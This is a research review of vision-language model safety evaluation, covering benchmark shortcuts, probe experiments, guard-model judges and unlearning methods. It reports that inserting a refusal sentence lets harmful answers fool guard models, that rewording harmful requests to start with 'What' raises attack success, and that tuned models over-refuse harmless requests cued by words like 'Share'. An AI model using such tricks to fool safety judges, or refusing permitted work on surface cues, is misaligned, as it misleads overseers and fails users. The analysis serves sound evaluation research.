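In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues found that text-only unlearning made VLMs safer than fine-tuning on image-text pairs did, with less data and computing. Unlearning trains a model to stop producing harmful content without giving it refusals to imitate. The result was surprising because text-only training contains nothing about images, so it should not help a model recognise a dangerous one. Hu and colleagues set out to explain this result.

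Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the text in older benchmarks usually repeats whatever is risky in the image. In one example, a gambling picture comes with a request for a guide to setting up an online gambling site. A model can refuse this request without using the picture.

To measure the problem, they had a judge model, LlamaGuard3-11B-Vision, classify each request twice, first with its image and then from the text alone.

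| Benchmark | Harmful with image and text | Also harmful from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench (the questions behind FigStep) | 54.80% | 54.40% |
| JailbreakV | 65.36% | 65.00% |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91% | 30.00% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% |

*Results reported by Hu and colleagues.*

Removing the image changed almost none of the verdicts. However, a judge that ignored images would produce the same table, so the retraining results are better evidence:

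| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 51.1% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| VLGuard | 81.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| SPA-VL, DPO | 97.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% |
| SPA-VL, PPO | 88.0% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 35.5% |
| Text-only fine-tuning | 95.8% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| Text-only unlearning | 95.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% | not reported |

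*Share of safe answers reported by Hu and colleagues. On VLSBench, an answer with a warning also counts as safe.*

Text-only unlearning matched the image-text methods on the three older benchmarks, but in this re-run it also left the model repeating itself and scoring zero on MME and MM-Vet, two tests of general ability. Text-only fine-tuning on refusals is the more convincing case because that model scored 30.6 on MM-Vet, slightly above the untuned model's 29.8.

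Text-only training can work when the text of a request reveals the harm, but it doesn't always. VLGuard's harmful requests about safe images also state the harm in words, yet the text-only examples that Zong and colleagues tried barely reduced the share of these requests that LLaVA answered. The choice of text examples and training settings must also matter.

### What VLSBench measures

VLSBench has 2,241 image-question pairs in which the danger is in the picture and the question is worded neutrally. For example, one question asks how much to use for fast results, and the picture shows drugs and syringes. Language models wrote harmful questions about risky objects and scenes, and GPT-4o then rewrote each question to remove the harmful wording while keeping its meaning. Some pictures came from existing collections, and an image generator made the rest. GPT-4o and the researchers removed pairs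 that were not harmful or whose picture and question did not match.

Fine-tuning with images produced more safe answers on this benchmark than text-only fine-tuning in all three models that Hu and colleagues compared. LLaVA-1.5-13B gave safe answers 28.0% of the time after fine-tuning on VLGuard and 14.7% after text-only fine-tuning. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 13.8% before tuning to 78.4% with VLGuard and 67.4% with text only.

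The Qwen result fits their conclusion less well than they suggest. Text-only training raised the score by 54 points, compared with 65 for VLGuard, on a benchmark designed to require the picture. The training may have restored the model's tendency to refuse, which then extended to dangers shown in the picture. It may also have made the model more cautious about every request. VLSBench contains only unsafe pairs, so a model that attached a warning to every answer would score 100%.

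Two of their smaller experiments suggest that wariness can account for much of the score. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's safe answers from 6.6% to 44.5% on 500 of the pairs, more than any of the training methods achieved on the full benchmark. On 200 pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B gave more safe answers without the picture (29.5%) than with it (16.0%), even though it needed the picture to detect the danger. In some of these answers, the model may only have pointed out that no picture was attached.

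### Cues in the pixels and in the wording

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the blank-image tests, audited five benchmarks for the opposite problem, where the picture alone reveals the answer. They first trained a simple classifier on a coarse grid of each picture's colours. Its AUROC was 0.989 for VLGuard, 1.000 for MMSafeAware and 0.895 for a small part of MOSSBench. It was much lower for VSCBench (0.593) and MSSBench (0.586).

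VLGuard's figure needs some care. The audited part has 557 pictures with more than one request, which are the safe pictures that VLGuard pairs with both a harmless and a harmful request. The other 442 are harmful pictures with one request each. Someone who knew exactly which pictures were harmful could identify every case with a harmful picture, but could only guess between the two requests about a safe one. Harmful pictures account for 44.2% of the unsafe cases, so the AUROC of this perfect picture-only rule would be

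0.442 × 1 + 0.558 × 0.5 = 0.721

Zhang and colleagues report the same ceiling. The 0.989 therefore appears to measure how well colours separate safe pictures from harmful ones, not how well they separate requests a model should answer from requests it should refuse. VLGuard's design prevents a picture-only rule from solving the whole test. But no request in it appears with both labels, so a model never has to judge the same words differently for different pictures.

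A more capable classifier could also solve much of VSCBench and MSSBench from pictures alone. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states that Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B compute for the image tokens. These models process the image before the request, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so these states contain no information about the request. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that changing the request did not change the states at all. On pictures absent from their training data, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.899.

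MSSBench allows a shortcut because each of its pictures always has the same label. A model cannot do well by reading only the question, but it could do well by objecting to every dangerous-looking scene, whatever the user asked. Good MSSBench scores therefore do not show that a tuned model used the question and picture together.

To remove the picture cue, the researchers used 198 MOSSBench photographs, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request. The picture alone therefore can't reveal which request is harmful, but the wording still can. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B given a plain gray image instead of the photograph scored 0.9645, slightly better than the 0.9390 of a probe given the real photograph. Obvious danger words do not explain this, because on the 133 pairs containing none of 80 listed danger terms, the probes with gray images still scored 0.976 for Qwen3-VL and 0.973 for SmolVLM2.

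In the earlier result, Long and colleagues' VLGuard-tuned LLaVA refused many of MOSSBench's harmless requests. That looks worse now, because a classifier trained on pairs of harmless and harmful requests can tell them apart almost perfectly from the wording alone.

### Crossing scenes with requests

Zhang and colleagues then built a test that can't be solved from the picture or the text alone. Each group pairs two scenes with two requests, making four cases. The scenes might be a fresh dish and a spoiled one, and the requests might ask how to serve the dish or for a description of it. Only the case that asks how to serve the spoiled dish is unsafe. The test has 600 groups, made from MSSBench's scenes and questions plus eight requests for a description. A probe gets a group right if it gives the unsafe case the highest score.

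The table gives example scores for three rules. The first adds 1 for a request to serve the dish, the second adds 1 for a spoiled dish, and the third adds those two scores.

| Case | Text only | Image only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh dish, describe it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh dish, serve it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spoiled dish, describe it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spoiled dish, serve it (unsafe) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

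No text-only rule can get more than half of the groups right, for these reasons:

1. A text-only rule must give the same score to two cases with the same request. The unsafe case therefore always ties with serving the fresh dish.
2. If the rule gives "serve" the higher score, those two cases share first place. Breaking the tie at random puts the unsafe case first half the time.
3. If the rule gives "describe" the higher score, the unsafe case never comes first. If it scores both requests equally, all four cases tie, and the unsafe one comes first a quarter of the time.
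4. The best possible result in any group is therefore one half, and an average over many groups cannot exceed that.

The same argument applies to an image-only rule, which always scores the unsafe case the same as the case of describing the spoiled dish. The AUROC over all cases is a weaker check, because a text-only rule can rank the unsafe case above two of the three safe ones and tie it with the third. That gives an AUROC of (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.83, which could pass for a respectable result.

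Probes with access to both the picture and the request got 95.8% of the groups right in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% in those of SmolVLM2-2.2B, while no probe with access to only one exceeded 50%. The models' internal states therefore contain information about both the scene and the request.

But the sum column shows that a rule can pass this test by adding a risk score for the picture to one for the words, without taking into account how the scene and the request interact. Zhang and colleagues checked this by processing the picture and the text separately and giving a probe both sets of states side by side. The probe got 93.0% and 85.9% of the groups right, so most of the result doesn't require the picture and the text to interact inside the model.

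A stricter test would use two scenes and two requests, with each request safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. Suppose one photograph shows a red light for cars at a crossing and another shows a green one. The user asks either whether to drive on, which is unsafe at red, or whether to walk across in front of the cars, which is unsafe at green. If a rule only adds a score for the picture to a score for the request, the two unsafe cases have the same total as the two safe ones, because each pair includes both pictures and both requests once. The rule therefore cannot score both unsafe cases above both safe ones, so a model that passed would have to consider the picture and the request together rather than score them separately.

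### A rule that uses only image size

The other November audit, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026), found that a picture's size, which has nothing to do with what it shows, predicts most of the labels in the chat part of MSSBench. Calling every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe, and every other picture safe, gives the right label for 82.3% of the 1,200 cases. The safe pictures came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, while the benchmark's makers found the unsafe ones on the web, where pictures are often larger.

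They compared this rule with seven commercial models, which had to label each case as safe or unsafe. They also selected 88 pairs from MSSBench in which the safe and unsafe pictures are similar in size.

| Model or rule | All 1,200 cases | Corrected split, 88 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 79.5% |
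| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 66.5% |

*Accuracy reported by Barrios and Barrios.*

On the full set, the size rule beat four of the models. It also scored higher than Muse Spark and DeepSeek, but those two leads could be due to chance. On the corrected split, the rule fell to chance level, while every model stayed well above that level. The split still contains some shortcut cues. A classifier that used size, compression and other file properties reached an AUROC of 0.60 on it, and the web pictures may also differ from the COCO photographs in style.

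Barrios and Barrios found a different problem in HoliSafe, which pairs a safe and an unsafe request with the same picture. Without the picture, the best of 14 open models reached an AUROC of 0.914, and seven models did better than they did with it. HoliSafe scores are therefore poor evidence of visual reasoning.

### Whether models use the cues

The commercial models' scores on the corrected split suggest that they did not depend on image size, since their accuracy should otherwise have fallen along with the rule's. Barrios and Barrios also checked five models on the 212 cases where the rule gives the wrong label. A model that relied on size would do worse on these cases, but none of the five did clearly worse on either the safe or the unsafe ones.

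They tested the cue more directly by padding every picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The AUROC of the two best open models on MSSBench chat fell only slightly, from 0.859 to 0.846 for Qwen3.5-2B and from 0.860 to 0.853 for LFM2.5-VL-3B. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, improved from 0.658 to 0.754. The pictures' original format may have been lowering its score.

A model that never trained on MSSBench had little chance to learn that large pictures there are unsafe. The risk of learning such a shortcut is greater with VLGuard, because developers train on one part of it and often test on another drawn from the same collections. A model that learned to refuse based on VLGuard's colours would still benefit from that cue in the test. But most of Wang and colleagues' models did about as well when trained on unrelated pictures, so they did not need the colour cue to refuse.

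The evidence for the "Share" shortcut is stronger because Chen and colleagues changed the cue itself. Neither audit reports a comparable experiment linking VLGuard's colours to refusals.

Even useful information inside a model may have little effect on its answers. On MSSBench chat, Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe picture a higher risk score than the safe one in 88.0% of pairs, but labelled only 69.8% of the cases correctly. Barrios and Barrios split this gap into three parts:

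R − A = (A* − A) + (AUROC − A*) + (R − AUROC)

R is the share of pairs ranked correctly, A is the accuracy of the model's labels, and A* is the best accuracy that any single threshold could give. The first part, 9.3 points here, comes from a badly placed threshold. The second, 6.9 points, comes from overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe cases. The third, 2.1 points, arises because scores are easier to compare within a pair than across different situations. Developers could therefore close about half of the gap by moving the threshold, without making the model better at separating safe cases from unsafe ones.

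The gap was wider when the model answered in its own words. Qwen3.5-2B ranked 92.0% of 150 pairs correctly, but its ordinary answers mentioned a risk for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. In one pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. The model rated the track as riskier but gave the settings without mentioning the danger.

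### Judges that respond to apologies

The models that score the answers can also rely on shortcuts. Keyword matching often gives different results from judge models, and many researchers now prefer guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. Feng, Zang and colleagues reported in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026) that many guard models treat refusal language as a sign that an answer is harmless.

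The cause is probably an imbalance in the training data, similar to the one behind the "Share" effect. WildGuardMix, a common training set for guard models, has 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". In another set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard model trained on either set can learn that an apology means a safe answer.

To test this, Feng and colleagues inserted one sentence into each of a set of answers that people had labelled harmful. The sentence was either a refusal, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request," or a control, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of France.

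| Guard model | Harmful answers detected, unchanged | Verdicts switched by a refusal sentence | Verdicts switched by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | not reported |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

*Results reported by Feng and colleagues, as shares of all 282 harmful answers. A verdict counts as switched if any of three sentences at the start of the answer changed it from harmful to harmless.*

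More complete refusals had a stronger effect on WildGuard-7B. "I cannot" switched 4.6% of its verdicts, and the full apology quoted above switched 37.7%. The words "fulfill your request" on their own switched none. Refusals switched the Nemotron guard's verdicts at barely more than the control rate. Its training data also includes other kinds of safe answer, such as explaining a danger or offering an alternative. The guards differ in other ways too, but this pattern supports the imbalance as the cause.

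Suppose a VLM gives harmful answers to 200 of 1,000 harmful requests, so its true ASR is 20%. At the rates in the table, WildGuard-7B would detect 135 of these answers and report an ASR of 13.5%. If the VLM then learned to begin the same answers with the full apology, WildGuard would detect only about 59 and report 5.9%, less than half the earlier figure, even though the harmful content had not changed. With LlamaGuard3-8B, the reported ASR would fall only from about 12.5% to 11.2%.

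Safety fine-tuning makes this error more likely because it teaches a model to apologise. The error could affect Hu and colleagues' results on the older benchmarks, which they scored with LlamaGuard3-8B. Feng and colleagues tested guard models only on text conversations with inserted sentences, so the size of the error for real VLM answers is unknown. It would depend on how often a tuned model apologises and then complies.

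### Controls for a convincing evaluation

To show that safety fine-tuning taught a VLM to recognise harm, an evaluation would need several controls:

- Blind baselines. Researchers should report how well simple rules do with only the image file, only the picture and only the request. A tuned model that barely beats the best of these has not shown that it combines the picture and the request.
- Crossed cases. The test should pair the same request with safe and dangerous scenes, and the same scene with harmless and harmful requests. Some groups should follow the traffic-light design, so that adding up suspicious features is not enough.
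- New pictures and new sources. On MSSBench, a probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on Qwen3-VL's image states caught 88.0% of unsafe cases when many test pictures also appeared in the training data, but only 29.9% when none did. Probes moved between MSSBench and VSCBench had an AUROC of just 0.48 to 0.67. A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless cases on MSSBench flagged up to 79.5% of those on VSCBench.
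- Changes to one cue at a time. Researchers should alter the suspected cue, such as an opening word or the image size, while keeping the meaning the same. If refusals change, the model uses the cue.
- Both error rates. The test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and a comparison with the untuned model at a matched refusal rate.
- Checks on labels and judges. People should read a sample of the cases and answers. When one person checked 20 situations that MSSBench labels unsafe because they are offensive, without knowing the labels, that person saw danger in only four. Researchers can also add apologies to answers they know to be harmful and see whether the judge still catches them.

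Such a test must also include enough pairs to distinguish models with similar accuracy. With the 88 pairs in the corrected MSSBench split, Barrios and Barrios could not reliably distinguish commercial models whose accuracy differed by 4.5 points or less. Neither of the November audits compared a model before and after safety fine-tuning. Running the crossed test on LLaVA or Qwen3-VL before and after training on VLGuard would show whether the training made the models better at using the scene and the request together.

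## Does training without refusal labels avoid the problem?

If over-prudence comes from a link between refusals and words such as "share", training without refusals should not create it. Chen and colleagues tested this with unlearning, using VLGuard's harmful requests but none of its refusals. This cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on VLGuard from 64.25% to 1.29%. After unlearning, the model refused 7.56% of harmless requests rewritten to begin with "Share", compared with 91.76% after ordinary safety fine-tuning.

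However, this model rarely refuses harmful requests either. It gives irrelevant answers to 93.96% of them, and Chen and colleagues did not report how often it gives irrelevant answers to harmless requests. It may still react to "Share" in a way that counting refusals would not detect.

### Two losses that need no refusals

Chen and colleagues kept the form of the ordinary safety fine-tuning objective, ℓᵤ + γ · ℓᵣ, but replaced ℓᵤ, the term that rewards refusals. They tried two replacements, both from research on text-only models.

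Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material. Its loss is the average over the unsafe examples x of

‖M(x) − c · v‖²

M(x) is the model's hidden state for x at a chosen layer, v is a random vector, and c sets how far along v the target lies. Chen and colleagues used layers 4, 5 and 6 and set c to 10. Each x was a harmful request joined to a harmful answer that the original model had given. Training pushes the hidden states for all these examples towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers lose the information they need to write a useful answer.

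Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes unwanted outputs less likely than they were in a frozen copy of the original model. Its loss is the average of

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log r), where r = π(x) / π₀(x)

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β was 0.6. With r = π/π₀, the loss simplifies to (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), which falls as r falls. Its gradient is weighted by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and about 0.12 once r has dropped to 0.01. Training therefore suppresses an output less strongly once it has become unlikely. Plain gradient ascent, an older method, keeps the weight at 1 and often damages the model's other abilities.

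In the usual form of NPO, π is the probability of an unwanted answer to a request. Chen and colleagues write π as a function of x alone, and they trained on the harmful questions without answers, so it is unclear which output became less likely. If that output was the text of the question, NPO acted directly on the question's wording, including its opening word.

Both methods could also ruin the model's ordinary answers. To prevent this, the researchers gave ℓᵣ two parts:

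ℓᵣ = ℓ_ft + α · ℓ_keep

The term ℓ_ft is the normal training loss on LLaVA's instruction data and VLGuard's harmless examples. The researchers added it because unlearning losses applied directly to VLMs often made training unstable or caused the model to collapse. For RMU, ℓ_keep is the squared distance between the new and original hidden states for harmless examples. For NPO, ℓ_keep penalises making those examples less likely. The researchers set α to 1.

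### Fewer refusals at a small cost in accuracy

| Model and training | VLGuard harmless refused, original → "Share" | SPA-VL harmless refused, original → "Share" | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no safety tuning | 0.36% → 0.36% | 14.72% → 9.81% | 78.53% |
| 7B, mixed fine-tuning | 4.48% → 91.76% | 68.68% → 98.87% | 78.23% |
| 7B, NPO | 2.51% → 11.69% | 16.60% → 17.36% | 77.34% |
| 7B, RMU | 1.25% → 7.56% | 18.11% → 19.24% | 77.04% |
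| 13B, no safety tuning | 0.54% → 0.72% | 19.62% → 14.34% | 79.99% |
| 13B, NPO | 2.33% → 10.65% | 23.77% → 27.92% | 78.31% |
| 13B, RMU | 1.61% → 9.36% | 25.90% → 29.43% | 77.98% |

*Results for LLaVA-1.5 reported by Chen and colleagues.*

The SPA-VL results matter most for ordinary use, because they show a large difference between RMU and mixed fine-tuning on requests that were not rewritten. RMU raised the 7B model's refusal rate on harmless SPA-VL requests by 3 percentage points, compared with 54 for mixed fine-tuning. The two methods were almost equally safe on SPA-VL's harmful requests, with ASRs of 14.34% and 17.73%, down from 46.42% before tuning.

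RMU slightly reduced accuracy on both benchmarks for both model sizes. The 7B model's score fell by 1.5 points on VQAv2 and 1.8 on ScienceQA, and the 13B model lost about two points on each.

Unlearning also made the models harder to mislead by rewording harmful requests. More than 80% of VLGuard's harmless requests begin with "what", so a tuned model can learn to treat that word as a cue to answer. Chen and colleagues rewrote each harmful VLGuard request three ways to begin with "What" and counted any harmful answer as a success. The ASR rose to 54.98% for the mixed-tuned 7B model, but only to 12.92% with NPO and 10.18% with RMU.

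### What the models say instead of refusing

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful requests answered | Irrelevant answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 64.25% | 30.09% | 5.66% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 0.23% | 0% | 99.77% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 46.42% | 51.09% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 93.96% | 4.75% |

*Responses to VLGuard's harmful requests in their original wording, reported by Chen and colleagues.*

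The NPO model refused 51% of the harmful requests although no training example contained a refusal. Suppressing harmful answers must make other responses more common, but this explains only part of the rise. Among the untuned model's responses that did not help with the request, 16% were refusals. If NPO had only removed the harmful answers and kept that proportion, refusals would have risen to about 16%. The training seems to have revived a tendency to refuse that the language model already had, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that image training suppresses this tendency but does not erase it.

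The judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, had to label an answer relevant if it was detailed, well organised and clearly addressed the question and picture, and irrelevant if it was vague, badly written or nonsensical. It did not have to decide whether the answer was harmful. A clumsy answer with some dangerous information could therefore count as safe, and a clear warning could count as a successful attack. This standard also explains how the untuned model could give "irrelevant" answers to 30% of the requests.

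When someone wants help with a crime, a useless answer prevents harm about as well as a refusal, but it is worse than a refusal for a person with a legitimate reason for asking. A person who is refused knows that the model will not help and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, while someone who gets an unrelated answer may not realize this and may believe the answer if it sounds plausible. Developers would also find these errors harder to detect, since searching the logs for apologies would miss them.

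In *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2025) examined such replacement answers in a privacy setting. They trained LLaVA-1.6 to stop giving personal details about certain celebrities. Every method they tried did stop it, but the answers were often useless. In one example, a model trained by gradient ascent repeated the word "known", a model trained with NPO returned nothing, and a model trained on random answers named the wrong person.

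Their own method adds a target, a description of visible features such as hair and clothing. It scored 3.4 for informativeness on the Mistral version of the model, compared with 1.6 for NPO. A developer could use the same approach for harmful requests, with a short explanation or a safe alternative as the target. But this would bring back a fixed kind of answer for the unsafe examples, and an opening word could predict that answer just as "share" came to predict an apology.

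### Irrelevant answers to harmless requests

Chen and colleagues separated irrelevant answers from refusals for harmful requests, but reported only refusals for harmless ones. The refusal rate is a reasonable measure for ordinary fine-tuning, since the mixed-tuned model's safe responses were all refusals, but a poor one for RMU, where safe responses were irrelevant answers about 20 times as often as refusals.

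Suppose an RMU model receives 100 harmless requests beginning with "Share", refuses 8, gives irrelevant answers to 40 and answers 52 properly. Its reported refusal rate would be 8%, although it failed on 48 of the requests. The 40 is invented, and the true number could be close to zero. The accuracy scores rule out a general collapse, but the test questions look little like VLGuard's harmful requests, so the scores would not reveal a problem limited to requests that resemble those in VLGuard.

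Kim and colleagues' results show that unlearning can damage harmless answers without producing refusals. Their NPO model scored 1.60 for informativeness about celebrities it was supposed to remember, down from 3.87 before training. The score fell even though the training included a loss to protect those answers.

*Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with the "Share" study, counted both refusals and irrelevant answers on VLGuard. It used an NPO-style loss and varied how many unsafe examples the model received as images, text descriptions or both. Among the mixtures tested, the one that least affected harmless requests had 500 text examples and 500 that combined image and text. The model still refused or gave irrelevant answers to 16.8% of those requests. A mixture with 1,000 text examples led it to do so for more of the unsafe requests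 (97.5%), but also for more of the harmless ones.

The 16.8% is much higher than the 2.51% of harmless requests that Chen and colleagues' NPO model refused. The figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different training data and judges, and some irrelevant answers may come from the original model's ordinary mistakes. Still, Yao and colleagues reworded every question into a standard format, which should have removed most differences in opening words between the harmful and harmless sets. If so, a cue like "share" can't explain many of the remaining failures.

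### Whether the shortcut has gone

Chen and colleagues say their results support their diagnosis. The results show that most of the rise after the "Share" rewrite depended on the refusals in the data. But a model with no refusals to imitate would probably refuse less, whether or not it still relied on the opening word.

Unlearning doesn't train the model on refusals, but it still needs labels, because developers must divide the data into examples to forget and examples to keep. In VLGuard, every request that begins with "share" is in the group to forget. An RMU model could therefore learn to scramble its representation of any request that begins with "share", just as a fine-tuned model learns to refuse such requests.

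The remaining refusals suggest that the cue still has some effect. With RMU, the "Share" rewrite raised the 7B model's refusal rate on harmless VLGuard requests from 1.25% to 7.56%, while the untuned model's rate did not change. Using only a tenth of the safety data for unlearning reduced the rate after the rewrite to 1.97%, but raised the attack success rate from 1.29% to 7.51%. Less unlearning therefore weakened both the model's safety and its reaction to "Share".

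In *SafeEraser*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger effect of this kind with other unlearning methods. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on harmful questions about harmful pictures, then asked the same kinds of question about harmless pictures. Two of the methods in the table, gradient difference and the KL method, use no refusals. Both make harmful answers less likely, but gradient difference also trains on normal answers, while the KL method keeps the model's predictions on normal examples close to the original model's. Preference optimisation, as they use the term, trains the model to refuse.

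| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Refusals in training | New harmful requests refused | Questions about harmless pictures refused | The same, with harmless examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | No | 0% | 100% | 28.0% |
| KL method | No | 0% | 100% | 28.9% |
| Preference optimisation | Yes | 100% | 100% | 30.3% |

*Results reported by Chen, Deng and colleagues.*

Training without refusals did not change the results in the fourth column. Adding training examples that paired the harmful set's questions with harmless pictures and normal answers did help. A similar remedy reduced over-prudence in text-only models. Chen, Deng and colleagues conclude that the models had forgotten the prompts rather than the harmful knowledge.

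Their figures probably exaggerate the problem. Some of the questions ask for hurtful remarks about the people in a picture, which a model should decline even if the picture is harmless. The "refusals" counted for harmless pictures also seem to include meaningless answers, since the two methods that train without refusals never refused a harmful request. Both methods also seriously damaged the model's other abilities. Gradient difference reduced ScienceQA accuracy from 67.8% to zero, so some of its failures may have had little to do with the prompts. RMU and NPO were not tested here, and they reduced accuracy far less in the "Share" study.

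Direct evidence on RMU and NPO comes from text-only models. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn hazardous biology and computer security knowledge. They then tested it on general knowledge questions, replacing one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology data. The correct answer was unchanged, but accuracy fell by 19.0% with RMU and by 27.8% and 50.9% with two versions of NPO. It fell by 31.8% and 58.4% with methods that trained the model to prefer a refusal such as "I Don't Know".

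Dang and colleagues compare the term to the trigger in a backdoor attack, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave when a certain word appears. In their account, unlearning ties the words in the forgotten data to scrambled representations, and one of those words can then disrupt the model's answer to an unrelated question. They reduced the effect by adding small random changes to the representations of ordinary examples during training, which recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU.

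"Share" could act as a trigger in the same way, although it is a much more common word than "SARS-CoV-2". Researchers can test this directly for RMU because they know the random vector v. They could measure how closely the model's internal states M(x) align with v on harmless requests, before and after the "Share" rewrite. A clear rise would mean that the model still had the shortcut, whatever it then wrote. Counting irrelevant answers to the same requests would show how much this affected users.

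The "What" test is better evidence that unlearning weakens the dependence on opening words, because it counts irrelevant answers as well as refusals. With one rewrite of each harmful request, the share of requests that got no relevant answer fell from 98.71% to 94.94% for RMU, but from 99.77% to 75.34% for mixed fine-tuning. But a model that gave irrelevant answers to anything resembling VLGuard's harmful requests would also do well on this test, so the test needs the same count for harmless requests, which is missing.

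### Whether unlearning removes the knowledge

On a conference poster, Chen and colleagues describe unlearning as removing unsafe content directly instead of relying on shortcut-based refusal. In their experiments, the models stopped producing most of that content, even under an automated attack that adds misleading text to a request. These results don't establish that the knowledge is gone, and later studies of other unlearned VLMs suggest that much of it may remain.

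Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to forget the faces of three celebrities while remembering seven others. After unlearning with RMU, the model failed to name the forgotten people in 54.0% of cases, but in only 20.7% when the question included a general hint about the person. With NPO, the failure rate was 100% even with hints, but the model named the people it was supposed to remember in only 4.7% of cases, down from 81.1%. With most methods, a little further training on the forgotten faces brought the knowledge back.

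Forgetting a face is a narrower task than forgetting how to help with many kinds of harm, so these rates may not carry over to VLGuard. But *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with harmful requests. Changing how a request was presented often restored the suppressed answers in the three VLMs it studied. The training included a refusal as a target, however, so it did not test unlearning without refusals. *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (2026) proposes another method for VLMs but offers no formal guarantee that stronger prompts cannot recover the forgotten knowledge.

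Chen and colleagues did not retrain their unlearned models, so it is unknown whether the attack success rate would stay low after ordinary fine-tuning for another purpose. This matters most for open models, which anyone can train further.
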